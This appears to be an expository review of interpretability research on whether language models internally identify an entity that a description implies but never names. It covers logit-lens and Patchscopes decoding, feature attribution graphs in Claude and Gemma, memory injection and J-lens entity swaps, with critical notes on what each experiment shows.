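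Some of the substitutes do test this. Yang and colleagues replaced a person's spouse with the same person's father, mother, child or sibling, and a company's chief executive with its chief operating, technology or financial officer. Other substitutes are almost too strict, such as "the country which does not have" a given city as its capital. A model that doesn't account for the "not" would recall the same country for both phrases and fail the test, even if it had resolved the original. The averages combine the results for all of these substitutes.

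The objection still largely holds for the 7B model, where the right relation raised recall in only 63% of cases, and some of those increases may come from the word "singer" and its equivalents. It is weaker for the 70B model, where the right relation raised recall almost as often as the right starting entity did (76% and 78% of cases). Association by itself would give no advantage to the right relation. But to show that models select one person from several, an experiment would need to compare only people of the same kind and keep the starting entity fixed.

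### Right answers, wrong answers and back-patching

The described entity can often be decoded from a model's hidden states even when the model gets a two-hop prompt wrong. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues decoded it in 46% of cases whether the answer was right or wrong, and in Pythia 6.9B they decoded it slightly more often when the answer was wrong. The largest gap between right and wrong answers was 15 points, in Llama 2 7B. The model could recall both facts in all of these prompts, so it had often identified John Lennon and still failed to produce Yoko Ono.

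Biran and colleagues suggest that in these cases Lennon appears in the hidden states too late, after the layers that store facts about him have run. In four of the six models, the described entity first appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later on average for wrong answers than for correct ones. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, so the timings alone are not strong evidence for this explanation.

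A more direct test, called back-patching, copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones. Doing this at the last token of the starting entity produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the prompts that the models had got wrong. Doing it at the last token of the whole prompt did so for 36% to 62%.

These figures are upper bounds, since a prompt counts as a success if any one pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each of 496 pairs had an independent 0.2% chance of yielding the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 63% of prompts. The real pairs are not independent, and "Yoko Ono" is not a random word, so this calculation only illustrates how much choosing the best pair could contribute. Correctly answered prompts stayed at 100%, but this means only that at least one pair left the answer intact for each of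 them.

Chance doesn't explain all the successes, because the successful layer pairs were not spread evenly. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the end of the prompt worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as the "too late" explanation predicts. At the starting entity, it worked best when the copied state came from a fairly low layer. That looks more like a second attempt at identifying Lennon than the use of an identification made too late. A stricter experiment would choose one pair of layers using half of the prompts and test it on the other half. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, since only some pairs help and nobody knows in advance which.

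### Several candidates at once

A hidden state could contain several possible entities at once, each to some degree. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) used the logit lens to look for this in four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used 6,547 prompts about the birthplaces of celebrities, for example about the capital or telephone code of the country where someone was born. They recorded the scores of 117 countries, not just the correct one.

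In the middle layers, the scores of many countries rose together, usually with the correct one near the top. In later layers, their scores fell and those of possible final answers rose. The researchers illustrate this with a question about the first letter of the colour of a banana. If "yellow", "brown" and "green" rank in that order in the middle layers, then "y", "b" and "g" tend to rank in the same order at the end.

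Shalev and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the final scores of all candidate answers from the scores of 117 countries. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the linear model explained more than half of the variation on average, and it explained 86% for telephone codes in Llama-2-13B. The countries' middle-layer scores predicted the final answers better than the answers' own middle-layer scores did.

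The pattern also appeared for 100 invented people. When the language models were asked the same questions about them, the linear model fitted to real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variation on average. The language models presumably guessed a likely country from the sound of each name, and their guesses about capitals and telephone codes matched that country.

A model may never settle on one entity when it reads a description. For example, the hidden state at the end of "the birthplace of", followed by an obscure footballer's name, might encode France most strongly, and Belgium and Senegal much more weakly. Yang and colleagues' score would rise for the correct country even if it ranked third. Patchscopes would probably produce all three names at some point in thousands of attempts.

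Shalev and colleagues ran no interventions, and they say their results don't establish cause. They argue that matching order makes it hard to treat the two sets of scores as independent. But association alone could produce the same order in both lists, without the model using the country to find the capital. If the model associates a person strongly with France and weakly with Belgium, it probably also associates that person strongly with Paris and weakly with Brussels.

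### Whether the described entity comes first

Biran and colleagues interpret their timings to mean that the model finds Lennon at the end of "Imagine" before it finds Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that this order holds in general. They applied the same Patchscopes procedure to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with questions of two, three and four hops, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

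For two-hop questions, the averages match Biran and colleagues' findings. In Llama 3 8B, the described entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of the starting entity, and the final answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. For four-hop questions the order reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first intermediate entity at 5.6. Since the answer appeared before the first intermediate entity, the model can't have reached it by working through all three. GPT-J's averages did not reverse, with the first intermediate entity at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5.

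Among the 258 two-hop questions for which Liu and colleagues could decode both entities in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared before the described entity in 37%. For four-hop questions the share was 70%. *Layer-Order Inversion* describes two-hop questions as free of this reversal of the expected order, but that is true only of the averages.

This evidence depends on the earliest readings, which are the least reliable. Liu and colleagues point out that Patchscopes produces near-random text from shallow layers, often mentioning common entities such as countries and cities. Some of these match the right entity by coincidence. When they discarded the 90% of readings least similar to the question, the average layer for the described entity in two-hop questions moved from 4.6 to 6.3, and for the answer from 10.1 to 12.2. The reversal for four-hop questions narrowly remained, at 5.8 against 5.9. Coincidence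 would also affect answers more than described entities if the answers are countries or languages, because there are few of those.

Liu and colleagues liken the early answers to intuition. They propose that the wording at the end of a question prompts the model to recall likely answers before it has resolved the description, and that later layers then select among everything recalled. On this view, back-patching works by strengthening the early guess. To test whether the guess matters, they corrupted individual hidden states and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the end of the question did more damage than corrupting the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, it did much less.

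The described entity can still be decoded from the hidden states. At the end of the starting entity's name, Liu and colleagues often decoded the first intermediate entity more frequently than any other. But their results undermine the common inference that if Lennon is readable in layer 8 and Yoko Ono in layer 16, the model reached her through him, because in some questions it may have represented both all along.

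### Newer models and better decoders

LLaMA-2, GPT-J and Pythia are old and small by current standards, and their figures shouldn't be read as limits on what models can do. Newer work points towards more successful decoding, partly because the methods have improved. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained a small adapter for Patchscopes-style readings and left the language model itself unchanged. In its simplest version, the adapter multiplies a hidden state by one number and adds one fixed vector:

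$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

The resulting vector replaces an ordinary word in the second prompt. The adapter was trained on features and topics with written labels, so it could not have memorised which singer goes with which song. Pepper and colleagues could still use it to decode described entities that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's response. In a separate test, a larger version identified the topic of a prompt in 94% of cases, compared with about 1% without training. However, their procedure produces several candidate readings for each state by varying the strength of the inserted vector, and a researcher who doesn't already know the answer has to choose between them.

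Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, made that choice part of their test on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have 671 billion and about a trillion parameters. One question asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, so the model has to find Chandigarh without writing it. They placed meaningless tokens such as dots between the question and the answer and applied the logit lens to the hidden states at those tokens. They then gave the 50 highest-ranked tokens to another language model, the judge, which had to pick out the intermediate result without being told it. Across this and three other kinds of task, the best judge succeeded in 82% to 94% of cases. On sums of two recalled numbers, a Jacobian lens, which reads a state by its average effect on what the model will write, found the numbers in the same places. When DeepSeek V3 got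 those sums wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the total was not, much as Lennon was often readable in the smaller models when Yoko Ono was not.

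## Whether names and descriptions activate the same features

Researchers usually use a decoder to check whether a hidden state contains the name of the described entity. Comparing features is a broader test, because it measures what share of the features active at the end of "Stevie Wonder" are also active at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Very few researchers have made this comparison directly. Most of the evidence comes from work that compares different names for one entity or traces which features are active when a model answers a question containing a description.

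### Different names for one entity

Sakata and colleagues measured how closely mentions of the same entity cluster in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used about 164,500 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities. They averaged the hidden states of each entity's mentions to find the centre of its cluster, then assigned every mention to the cluster with the nearest centre.

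Two scores describe each cluster. Purity is the share of the cluster that belongs to its most common entity. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its own cluster. Suppose the data contain ten mentions of Stevie Wonder and ten of Michael Jackson, and Wonder's cluster ends up with nine mentions of Wonder and three of Jackson. Then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75, \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.90, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 0.75 \cdot 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

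The three stray mentions of Jackson lower the purity, and the one missing mention of Wonder lowers the inverse purity. $F_1$ combines the two and is low if either is low.

In thousands of dimensions, even random vectors score almost perfectly on this test, because each vector is included in its own entity's average and shifts that average towards itself. Sakata and colleagues therefore worked in 20 dimensions, where random vectors score close to zero. They used the entity labels to choose those dimensions, so the scores show that entities can be told apart, but not that identity is the most prominent information in a hidden state.

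They plotted $F_1$ against the difficulty of the mentions and took the area under the curve, which is roughly an average over easy and hard cases. For names that several entities share, such as "Oxford", the five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9. For entities with several names, they scored between 0.66 and 0.8. The two ranges aren't comparable, because the data were grouped by name for the first and by entity for the second. In Llama-2-7B, the score for entities with several names rose from 0.30 at the bottom of the network to 0.81 at layer 8 of 32. It fell in the later layers, perhaps because those layers prepare the next word.

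Scores dropped when an entity's names had little spelling in common. For cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which is also called "Taugrés", Llama-2-7B's $F_1$ was 0.5. To connect such names, the model has to have learned that they refer to the same entity, because the spelling doesn't show it. Descriptions also usually share little spelling with the names of the entities they describe, so these cases are a better guide to how the model handles descriptions than the average scores are.

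Even two names for the same organisation can lead a model to different answers. Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2-7B complete sentences such as "[name] was founded in" for 40 organisations, using each organisation's various names. When the names looked alike, the most common answer made up 71% of the completions on average, compared with 39% when they looked very different.

None of this tests descriptions. A few mentions in the data resemble them, such as "New Zealand Māori rugby union team" for the Māori All Blacks, but that phrase shares a word with the name and doesn't require a linking relation such as "singer of". The method would also work for descriptions, since a researcher could check whether the model's representation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" is nearest to Wonder's centre.

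Morand and colleagues, who had models write out a name from the hidden state at its last token, also tested only names. To check whether the method would work on any recent words, they tried random three-token sequences, and Phi-2 reproduced 9% of them, compared with about 65% of the names. Some of its errors are more informative than its successes. From the last token of "Rangoon", Phi-2 wrote "Yangon", the city's current name, and from "Major" it wrote "John Major", so these states evidently encoded more than spelling. But from "Roberto Mancini" it wrote "Carlo Mazzone", another name from Italian football, so that state may have encoded little more than the kind of person.

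Morand and colleagues applied their method to one description, "The City of Lights iconic landmark". They decoded Paris from the nickname and the Eiffel Tower from "landmark". In a version that used one trained vector for all layers, "Eiffel Tower" appeared only in the last layer, where it may be just the model's prediction of the next words. In another demonstration, they decoded "Mandelbrot" from "the latter" in a sentence that had already named him. But in the lowest layer the same method also gave "Mandelbrot" for the verb "meet" and for a comma, so this is weak evidence that the model had linked "the latter" to him.

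### A feature for Shakespeare

Features can, at least in principle, show which parts of two hidden states match, while clustering only compares whole states. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features of open models, lists one in Google's Gemma that seems to be about Shakespeare. When active, it raises the output score of the token "Shakespeare" most (by 2.33), and those of "Macbeth" (0.77), "Hamlet" (0.70) and "Chaucer" (0.69) by smaller amounts. It is active on about one in 12,500 tokens. Neuronpedia gives two explanations of it, "references to Shakespeare" and "shakespeare and beethoven", so even a feature this specific has no agreed meaning.

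Neuronpedia has no record of the texts that activate this feature, so there is no evidence on whether it is also active at the end of "the author of *Hamlet*". The tokens it promotes show how it affects the output, not when it is active. Even if a researcher found it active there, the title could be responsible, so a fair test would include "the murderer in *Hamlet*", which contains the same title but refers to Claudius.

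### The state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of features and descriptions. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin" with a probability of 98%. The prompt never names Texas. Dallas is the starting entity, and "the state containing Dallas" is a descriptive mention of Texas.

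A single unit in an MLP layer typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, in which 30 million features take the place of these units. Only a few features are active at any token, and many of them correspond to recognisable concepts. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the new component a cross-layer transcoder. It is trained to reproduce the output of the original MLP layers, and each feature reads from one layer but can write to all later layers.

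The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference between the original MLP output and the imitation as error terms, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt.

Fixing the attention weights makes it simple to calculate how much one feature contributes directly to another:

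$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target feature on this prompt. As an invented example, suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, while a feature for the word "state" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25. Dallas then contributes 2 to Texas, and "state" contributes 0.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of such contributions, from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. The researchers remove the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.

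The researchers labeled features by looking at the texts in which they are active and the words they promote. They grouped several features as "Texas" because these were active in various contexts related to Texas and weren't specific to Dallas or Austin. Another group represents "capital". One of its features responds to the word in several languages, so features can be fairly independent of wording. A third group, "say a capital", promotes the names of capital cities. The researchers put a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas in a fourth group, "say Austin", because on this prompt it mainly promotes the word "Austin".

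In the graph, the Dallas features, and to some extent the "state" features, activate the Texas features. The "capital" features activate "say a capital", and together Texas and "say a capital" promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "say Austin", which is a shortcut. The model seems to have used both routes at once.

### Suppressing and swapping the Texas features

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting each feature to minus two times its normal activation.

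| Suppressed group | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Texas | No word above 11%, with Austin at 6% |
| "State" | Austin (91%) |
| "Capital" | Texas (66%) |
| "Say a capital" | Texas (76%) |

When the Dallas features were suppressed, the model still gave state capitals but had lost the information about which state. Suppressing the Texas features almost eliminated "Austin", even though the Dallas features and the shortcut were still there. This suggests that most of the answer depends on the Texas features, although suppression this strong could also disrupt other computations that contribute to "Austin".

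The researchers also checked whether suppressing one group of features changed the others as the graph predicts. Those checks are weaker evidence than they look. In the layers it changes, the method holds features at their predicted values, so agreement is guaranteed in some cases. Lindsey and colleagues treat the changes in the model's answers as the most important test.

They then tried a swap. They ran the prompt again with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California in the same role. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places:

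| Description that supplied the features | Features inserted | Strength | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| the state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| the province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| the country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| the empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

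The text still contained "the state containing Dallas" in every case. A model that went straight from Dallas to Austin would not have answered "Constantinople", so the model must use the Texas features in an intermediate step to reach its answer. Places that aren't American states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a computation about states.

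### What the swap leaves open about names

The Dallas experiments are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas without reading its name and uses this representation. They are weaker evidence that the description and the name "Texas" activate the same features.

Only the labels connect these features to the name. Features that are active in texts about Texas, many of which presumably name it, were also active here. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't list the features active at "Texas" in a prompt such as "The capital of Texas is" and count how many were also active after "the state containing Dallas". The two lists might be nearly identical, or share only a few general features about the American South-West. The hand-made group doesn't show how much they overlap, since its features each represent a different, more specific thing about Texas.

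The California features also came from a description, "the state containing Oakland". The swap therefore shows that features from one description can replace features from another. To show that a name and a description are interchangeable, the researchers would have needed to take the California features from a text that names California. The researchers also asked the model only for capitals. If the inserted features represent California, they should also change the model's answers about the state's governor or largest city.

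It is also unclear how much the linking relation mattered, since the name "Dallas" may activate Texas features by itself, just as the title "Superstition" may bring up Stevie Wonder. Suppressing the features for "state" left "Austin" at 91%, which fits this possibility. A comparison with "the mayor of Dallas" would show what the relation adds.

The example may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as successes. These cases can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. On the other prompts, Claude may still have formed an intermediate entity that the graphs don't show, because the transcoder had no suitable feature or the error terms were too large to trace anything through them.

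Another experiment in the same paper gives more support to the idea that a model uses the same features for a word it reads and a word it has not yet written. Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. These appear to be the ordinary features for the word rather than special planning features. The researchers also tested a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This feature is active when the model reads the word in many contexts, even misspelled. When they activated it at the line break and suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", the most likely endings for the second line all contained "green".

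This partly answers the worry, based on small artificial models, that a model represents entities it has found and entities it has read in incompatible forms. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two can evidently share features. But "rabbit" is a common word that the model was about to write, whereas we wouldn't expect it to write "Texas" in its answer to the Dallas question. Lindsey and colleagues also found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

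### Open models

Several groups have repeated the Dallas analysis on models that anyone can download. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations, describe a result from Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Claude. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma activated Texas features first and then "say Austin" features. It also had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin, as Claude did. Neuronpedia hosts a public graph of Gemma-2-2B's response to the original wording of the prompt.

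The replication makes it unlikely that the Texas step is specific to one Anthropic model or one transcoder, since the early Gemma graphs used transcoders that treat each layer separately. It is weaker evidence of how often the step occurs, because it reuses the famous example. Each graph also records a single run, so it can show how a model reached Austin on one prompt but not directly how the model resolves descriptions in general.

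*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) swapped the entities in five prompts, including some about capitals, and compared the features before and after. Early features, whose average layer was 6.3, carried over to the altered prompt in 64% of cases. Features that promote a particular output word were more specialised, and their average layer was 16.4. Comparisons of names with descriptions should probably treat these two kinds separately. Early features could overlap because the questions have the same general form, and late ones because the two prompts have the same answer. The features that matter most for the described entity are those that change with the entity but stay the same when only the question about it changes.

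Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can break up structures that are continuous in the model's hidden states, which also complicates counting shared features. Other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers as a smooth helix, while graphs of the same arithmetic contain many narrow features that work like entries in a table. Entities could be split up in a similar way. If a transcoder has one feature for Texas in lists of states and another for Texas as the location of a city, the name and the description could activate different features even when the hidden states are very similar. Low overlap would then partly reflect the transcoder, so it makes sense to compare the hidden states directly too.

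### A direct comparison with everyday objects

Cárdenas Piepereit compared hidden states from descriptions directly with those from names, and found no earlier study that had done so layer by layer. The experiment used 200 everyday objects and three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. Each model read a description of an object followed by "This object is called", and the hidden state for the description came from the word "called". The hidden state for the name came from the last token of the name in "This object is called [name]", with no description before it. The experiment tested whether the state for each description was more similar to the state for the object's own name than to the states for ten other names.

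Because there are eleven candidates, guessing would put the right name first about 9% of the time. The score was the reciprocal of the right name's rank, so first place gives 1, second place gives 1/2, and so on. Guessing gives an average of

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{11}\right) \approx 0.27$$

The result also had to beat a comparison of the models' input vectors for the words in the description and the name, to rule out a match based only on related vocabulary. The descriptions yielded information about the name in all three models, both by these standards and in a second test that copied hidden states into another prompt. This held for newly written descriptions, paraphrases of them and dictionary definitions.

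Later checks weakened the result. Copying only the state at "called" had little effect halfway through the network. Cárdenas Piepereit found a clear effect when copying the states of every token in the description, but this comes close to giving the model the description again. The evidence for the similarity is therefore stronger than the evidence that one hidden state contains a usable equivalent of the name. The position tested also makes similarity more likely, because the name is the next word to predict after "This object is called". This is not the case when a description appears in the middle of a question.

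Everyday objects are also easier to identify, because a description can include both an object's appearance and its use, which gives the model several clues. They are less relevant to descriptions like "the singer of 'Superstition'", where the model has only one title and one relation and must recall a fact that connects them to a particular man. The models in the study are also far smaller than current ones.

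The same comparison for named people would not need new tools, since open models with published features, such as Gemma-2-2B, already exist.

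## Inserting or exchanging the unspoken entity

A model may represent Stevie Wonder when it reads "the singer of 'Superstition'" but produce its answer without using that representation. Researchers test whether the answer depends on it by changing the model's hidden states. They can add a representation of the missing name and see whether the model can use it, or they can change the entity the model has already identified, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

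### Adding the missing name

An early experiment compared prompts such as "George Washington fought in the" and "The first president of the United States fought in the". Both should continue with "Revolutionary War", but only the first names Washington. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) wrote 106 such pairs for *Memory Injections* and tested them on two GPT-2 models, with about 160 million and 840 million parameters. The smaller model gave the right next word an average probability of 15.7% after the name and 8.7% after the description. For the larger model, the figures were 28% and 15.7%. The models evidently stored some facts that they retrieved less well from the description than from the name.

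To see what went wrong, the researchers looked at individual attention heads. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights (the smaller GPT-2 has 12 per layer). The researchers applied the model's output layer to each head's contribution at the last token, which is in effect a logit lens for a single head.

| Prompt | Layer and head | Some of the head's 30 highest-ranked words |
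|---|---|---|
| George Washington fought in the | 9, 8 | Washington, Virginia, Jefferson, Lexington |
| The first president of the United States fought in the | 9, 8 | Trump, Washington, Obama, Nixon |
| John F Kennedy was assassinated by a person named | 10, 0 | Kennedy, JFK, Cuba, Oswald |
| The 35th president of the United States was assassinated by a person named | 10, 0 | assassination, bullets, gunmen, JFK |
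| Russia is mostly located on the continent of | 9, 8 | Moscow, Kremlin, Putin, Siberia |
| The largest country in the world is mostly located on the continent of | 9, 8 | the, and, in, of |

After Washington's name, the head contributed words connected with him and his time. After the description, it contributed words about presidents and politics in general, with "Trump" ranked above "Washington". "Oswald" ranked eighth after Kennedy's name but didn't make the top 30 after "the 35th president". This fits the idea that these heads retrieve facts about an entity only once earlier layers have identified it. But these are individual examples, and Sakarvadia and colleagues acknowledge that using the output layer to interpret heads in the middle of the network can be misleading.

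They then supplied the missing name themselves. Their method, memory injection, adds a vector to the output of one attention layer:

$$a^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = a^{\ell} + \tau \sum_i u_i$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $\ell$, $u_i$ is the vector that the output layer uses to score the $i$-th token of the name, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the injection. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the name's tokens. For the prompt "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", injecting "The Great Barrier Reef" raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. The table gives four more examples from the smaller model.

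| Prompt | Injected name | Right answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The God of Thunder is the son of | Thor | Odin | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| The first president to be assassinated succeeded in abolishing | Abraham Lincoln | slavery | 30.5% | 63.1% |
| The founder of Microsoft was born in the city of | Bill Gates | Seattle | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| The highest peak in the world is located in the | Mount Everest | Himalayan | 3.4% | 22.6% |

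At the best layer and strength, injection raised the right word's probability by an average of 45% in the smaller model and 68% in the larger one. These gains are relative, so a 45% rise would take a probability of 8.7% to about 12.6%. Injecting common words unrelated to the prompt lowered the probability by 4% to 10%, so the gains weren't simply an effect of disturbing the model.

The paper's headline figure, a gain of 424%, is less meaningful. It comes from 1,000 automatically generated prompts, such as one about the citizenship of the director of *Lilli's Marriage*. On these prompts, the smaller GPT-2 gave the right word an average probability of 0.086% after the description and 0.07% after the name. Even a 424% gain would raise 0.086% to less than half a percent. If the name doesn't help, the model probably never learned the second fact, and the injection can't have repaired a failed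 first hop.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also left out the most informative control, which would be to inject another president and check that "Thomas Jefferson" helps less than "George Washington". A name may raise the answer's probability by association alone, as "Bill Gates" might do for "Seattle" in almost any sentence about cities. And because the method only adds information, it shows that a model can use a supplied name, but not that the model forms anything similar by itself.

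### The Jacobian lens

Memory injection puts vectors from the output layer into the middle of the network, where the model may encode the same word differently. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) address this problem with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which they tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Take the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A tiny change to it spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer state at that position and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian records the size of these effects. The researchers averaged these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gave them one matrix per layer:

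$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the normalisation and output layer $W_U$ as usual:

$$\operatorname{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words that such a state tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. A Jacobian from a single text also reflects how the model uses a concept in that text, but averaging over many texts largely cancels out the effects of these particular uses.

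If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians, but over examples of one relation, so each of their matrices maps a subject to one kind of fact. The J-lens matrix isn't specific to any relation.

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, they become predictions of the next word. For one two-hop question with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars", but it produced only meaningless fragments until 58% of the way through.

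The method also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, which is the token's row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues call this direction a J-lens vector. The vector for "spider" captures what generally leads the model to write "spider", and building it doesn't require collecting descriptions of spiders. If the same vector also controls how the model handles a description of a spider, then the description and the word must share something inside the model. The Texas swap couldn't show this, because the California features came from another description.

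### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the J-lens finds it in the intermediate layers. To test whether the answer depends on it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the spider for an ant:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

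The two columns of the matrix $V$ are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". Multiplying the hidden state $h$ by the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives two numbers, $c$, which measure how much of each vector the state contains. The operation $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers, and the formula writes them back into the state.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let the vector for "spider" be $(1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "ant" $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the hidden state $(5.6, 0.8, 7)$. This state equals 5 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector plus $(0, 0, 7)$, so $c = (5, 1)$. Exchanging the two coefficients gives 1 times the spider vector plus 5 times the ant vector plus $(0, 0, 7)$, which equals $(4, 4, 7)$. The last number stays the same because both animal vectors have a zero in that position.

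When the researchers made this exchange at every token position, Claude's most likely answer changed from "8" to "6", although the text still described an animal that spins webs. If Claude had gone directly from "spins webs" to "8", the exchange would not have changed its answer.

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop factual prompts, replacing each original entity with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as successful only if the answer that fits the new entity became the most likely one. This happened for 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few prompts, the difference between the models (27 successes against 35) could be due to chance. But a random replacement is very unlikely to produce the right answer by accident, so even 54% is strong evidence that the models use the entity.

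Vectors from the logit lens also worked, but less often. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Li and colleagues had earlier used the logit lens to find the intermediate entity in two-hop questions and redirect the answer. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on the J-lens.

### Whether the vector already contains the answer

Spiders and the number eight often appear together, so the J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8". If the vector for "ant" also contains some of the vector for "6", the swap could insert the new answer without the model looking up how many legs an ant has.

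Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing the usual swap with one that exchanged the answers ("8" for "6"), applying each over different ranges of layers. If the entity swap worked only by inserting the answer, the two should take effect at the same depth. But in successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the entity swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. The model seems to need the layers in between to get from the animal to its number of legs. A hidden answer could still contribute a little, and the comparison leaves out the prompts on which the swap failed.

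A calculation provides a sharper test. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42 before it reaches 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because different steps remained, and a single answer stored in the vector for 63 could not explain both. This is only one example, and it involves numbers rather than people or places, but it shows that later layers can operate on an inserted value.

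When Claude had to give the Chinese antonym of the Chinese word for "small", the J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English. Exchanging their vectors for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The English words never appeared in the output, so the vectors must have represented something closer to their meanings.

### The small part that changes the answer

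A J-lens vector is only one direction, and the model's full representation of a described entity may contain much more. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation without using the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they collected prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the hidden states from these prompts and subtracted the average over all the entities in the test. They call the resulting vector a probe, although they computed it from averages rather than by training a classifier.

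They then split each probe into a J-lens part and a remainder. The J-lens part was the closest approximation to the probe that could be made by adding 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and it accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. On 90 two-hop prompts, they exchanged each part separately for the corresponding part of another entity's probe.

| What the researchers exchanged | Prompts on which the answer changed to match |
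|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two names | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held fixed | 6% |

Most of the remainder's influence on the answer passes through the J-lens part. A changed remainder could lead later layers to identify the new entity and write it back in J-lens form. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the J-lens part at its original values throughout the network, success fell from 28% to 6%.

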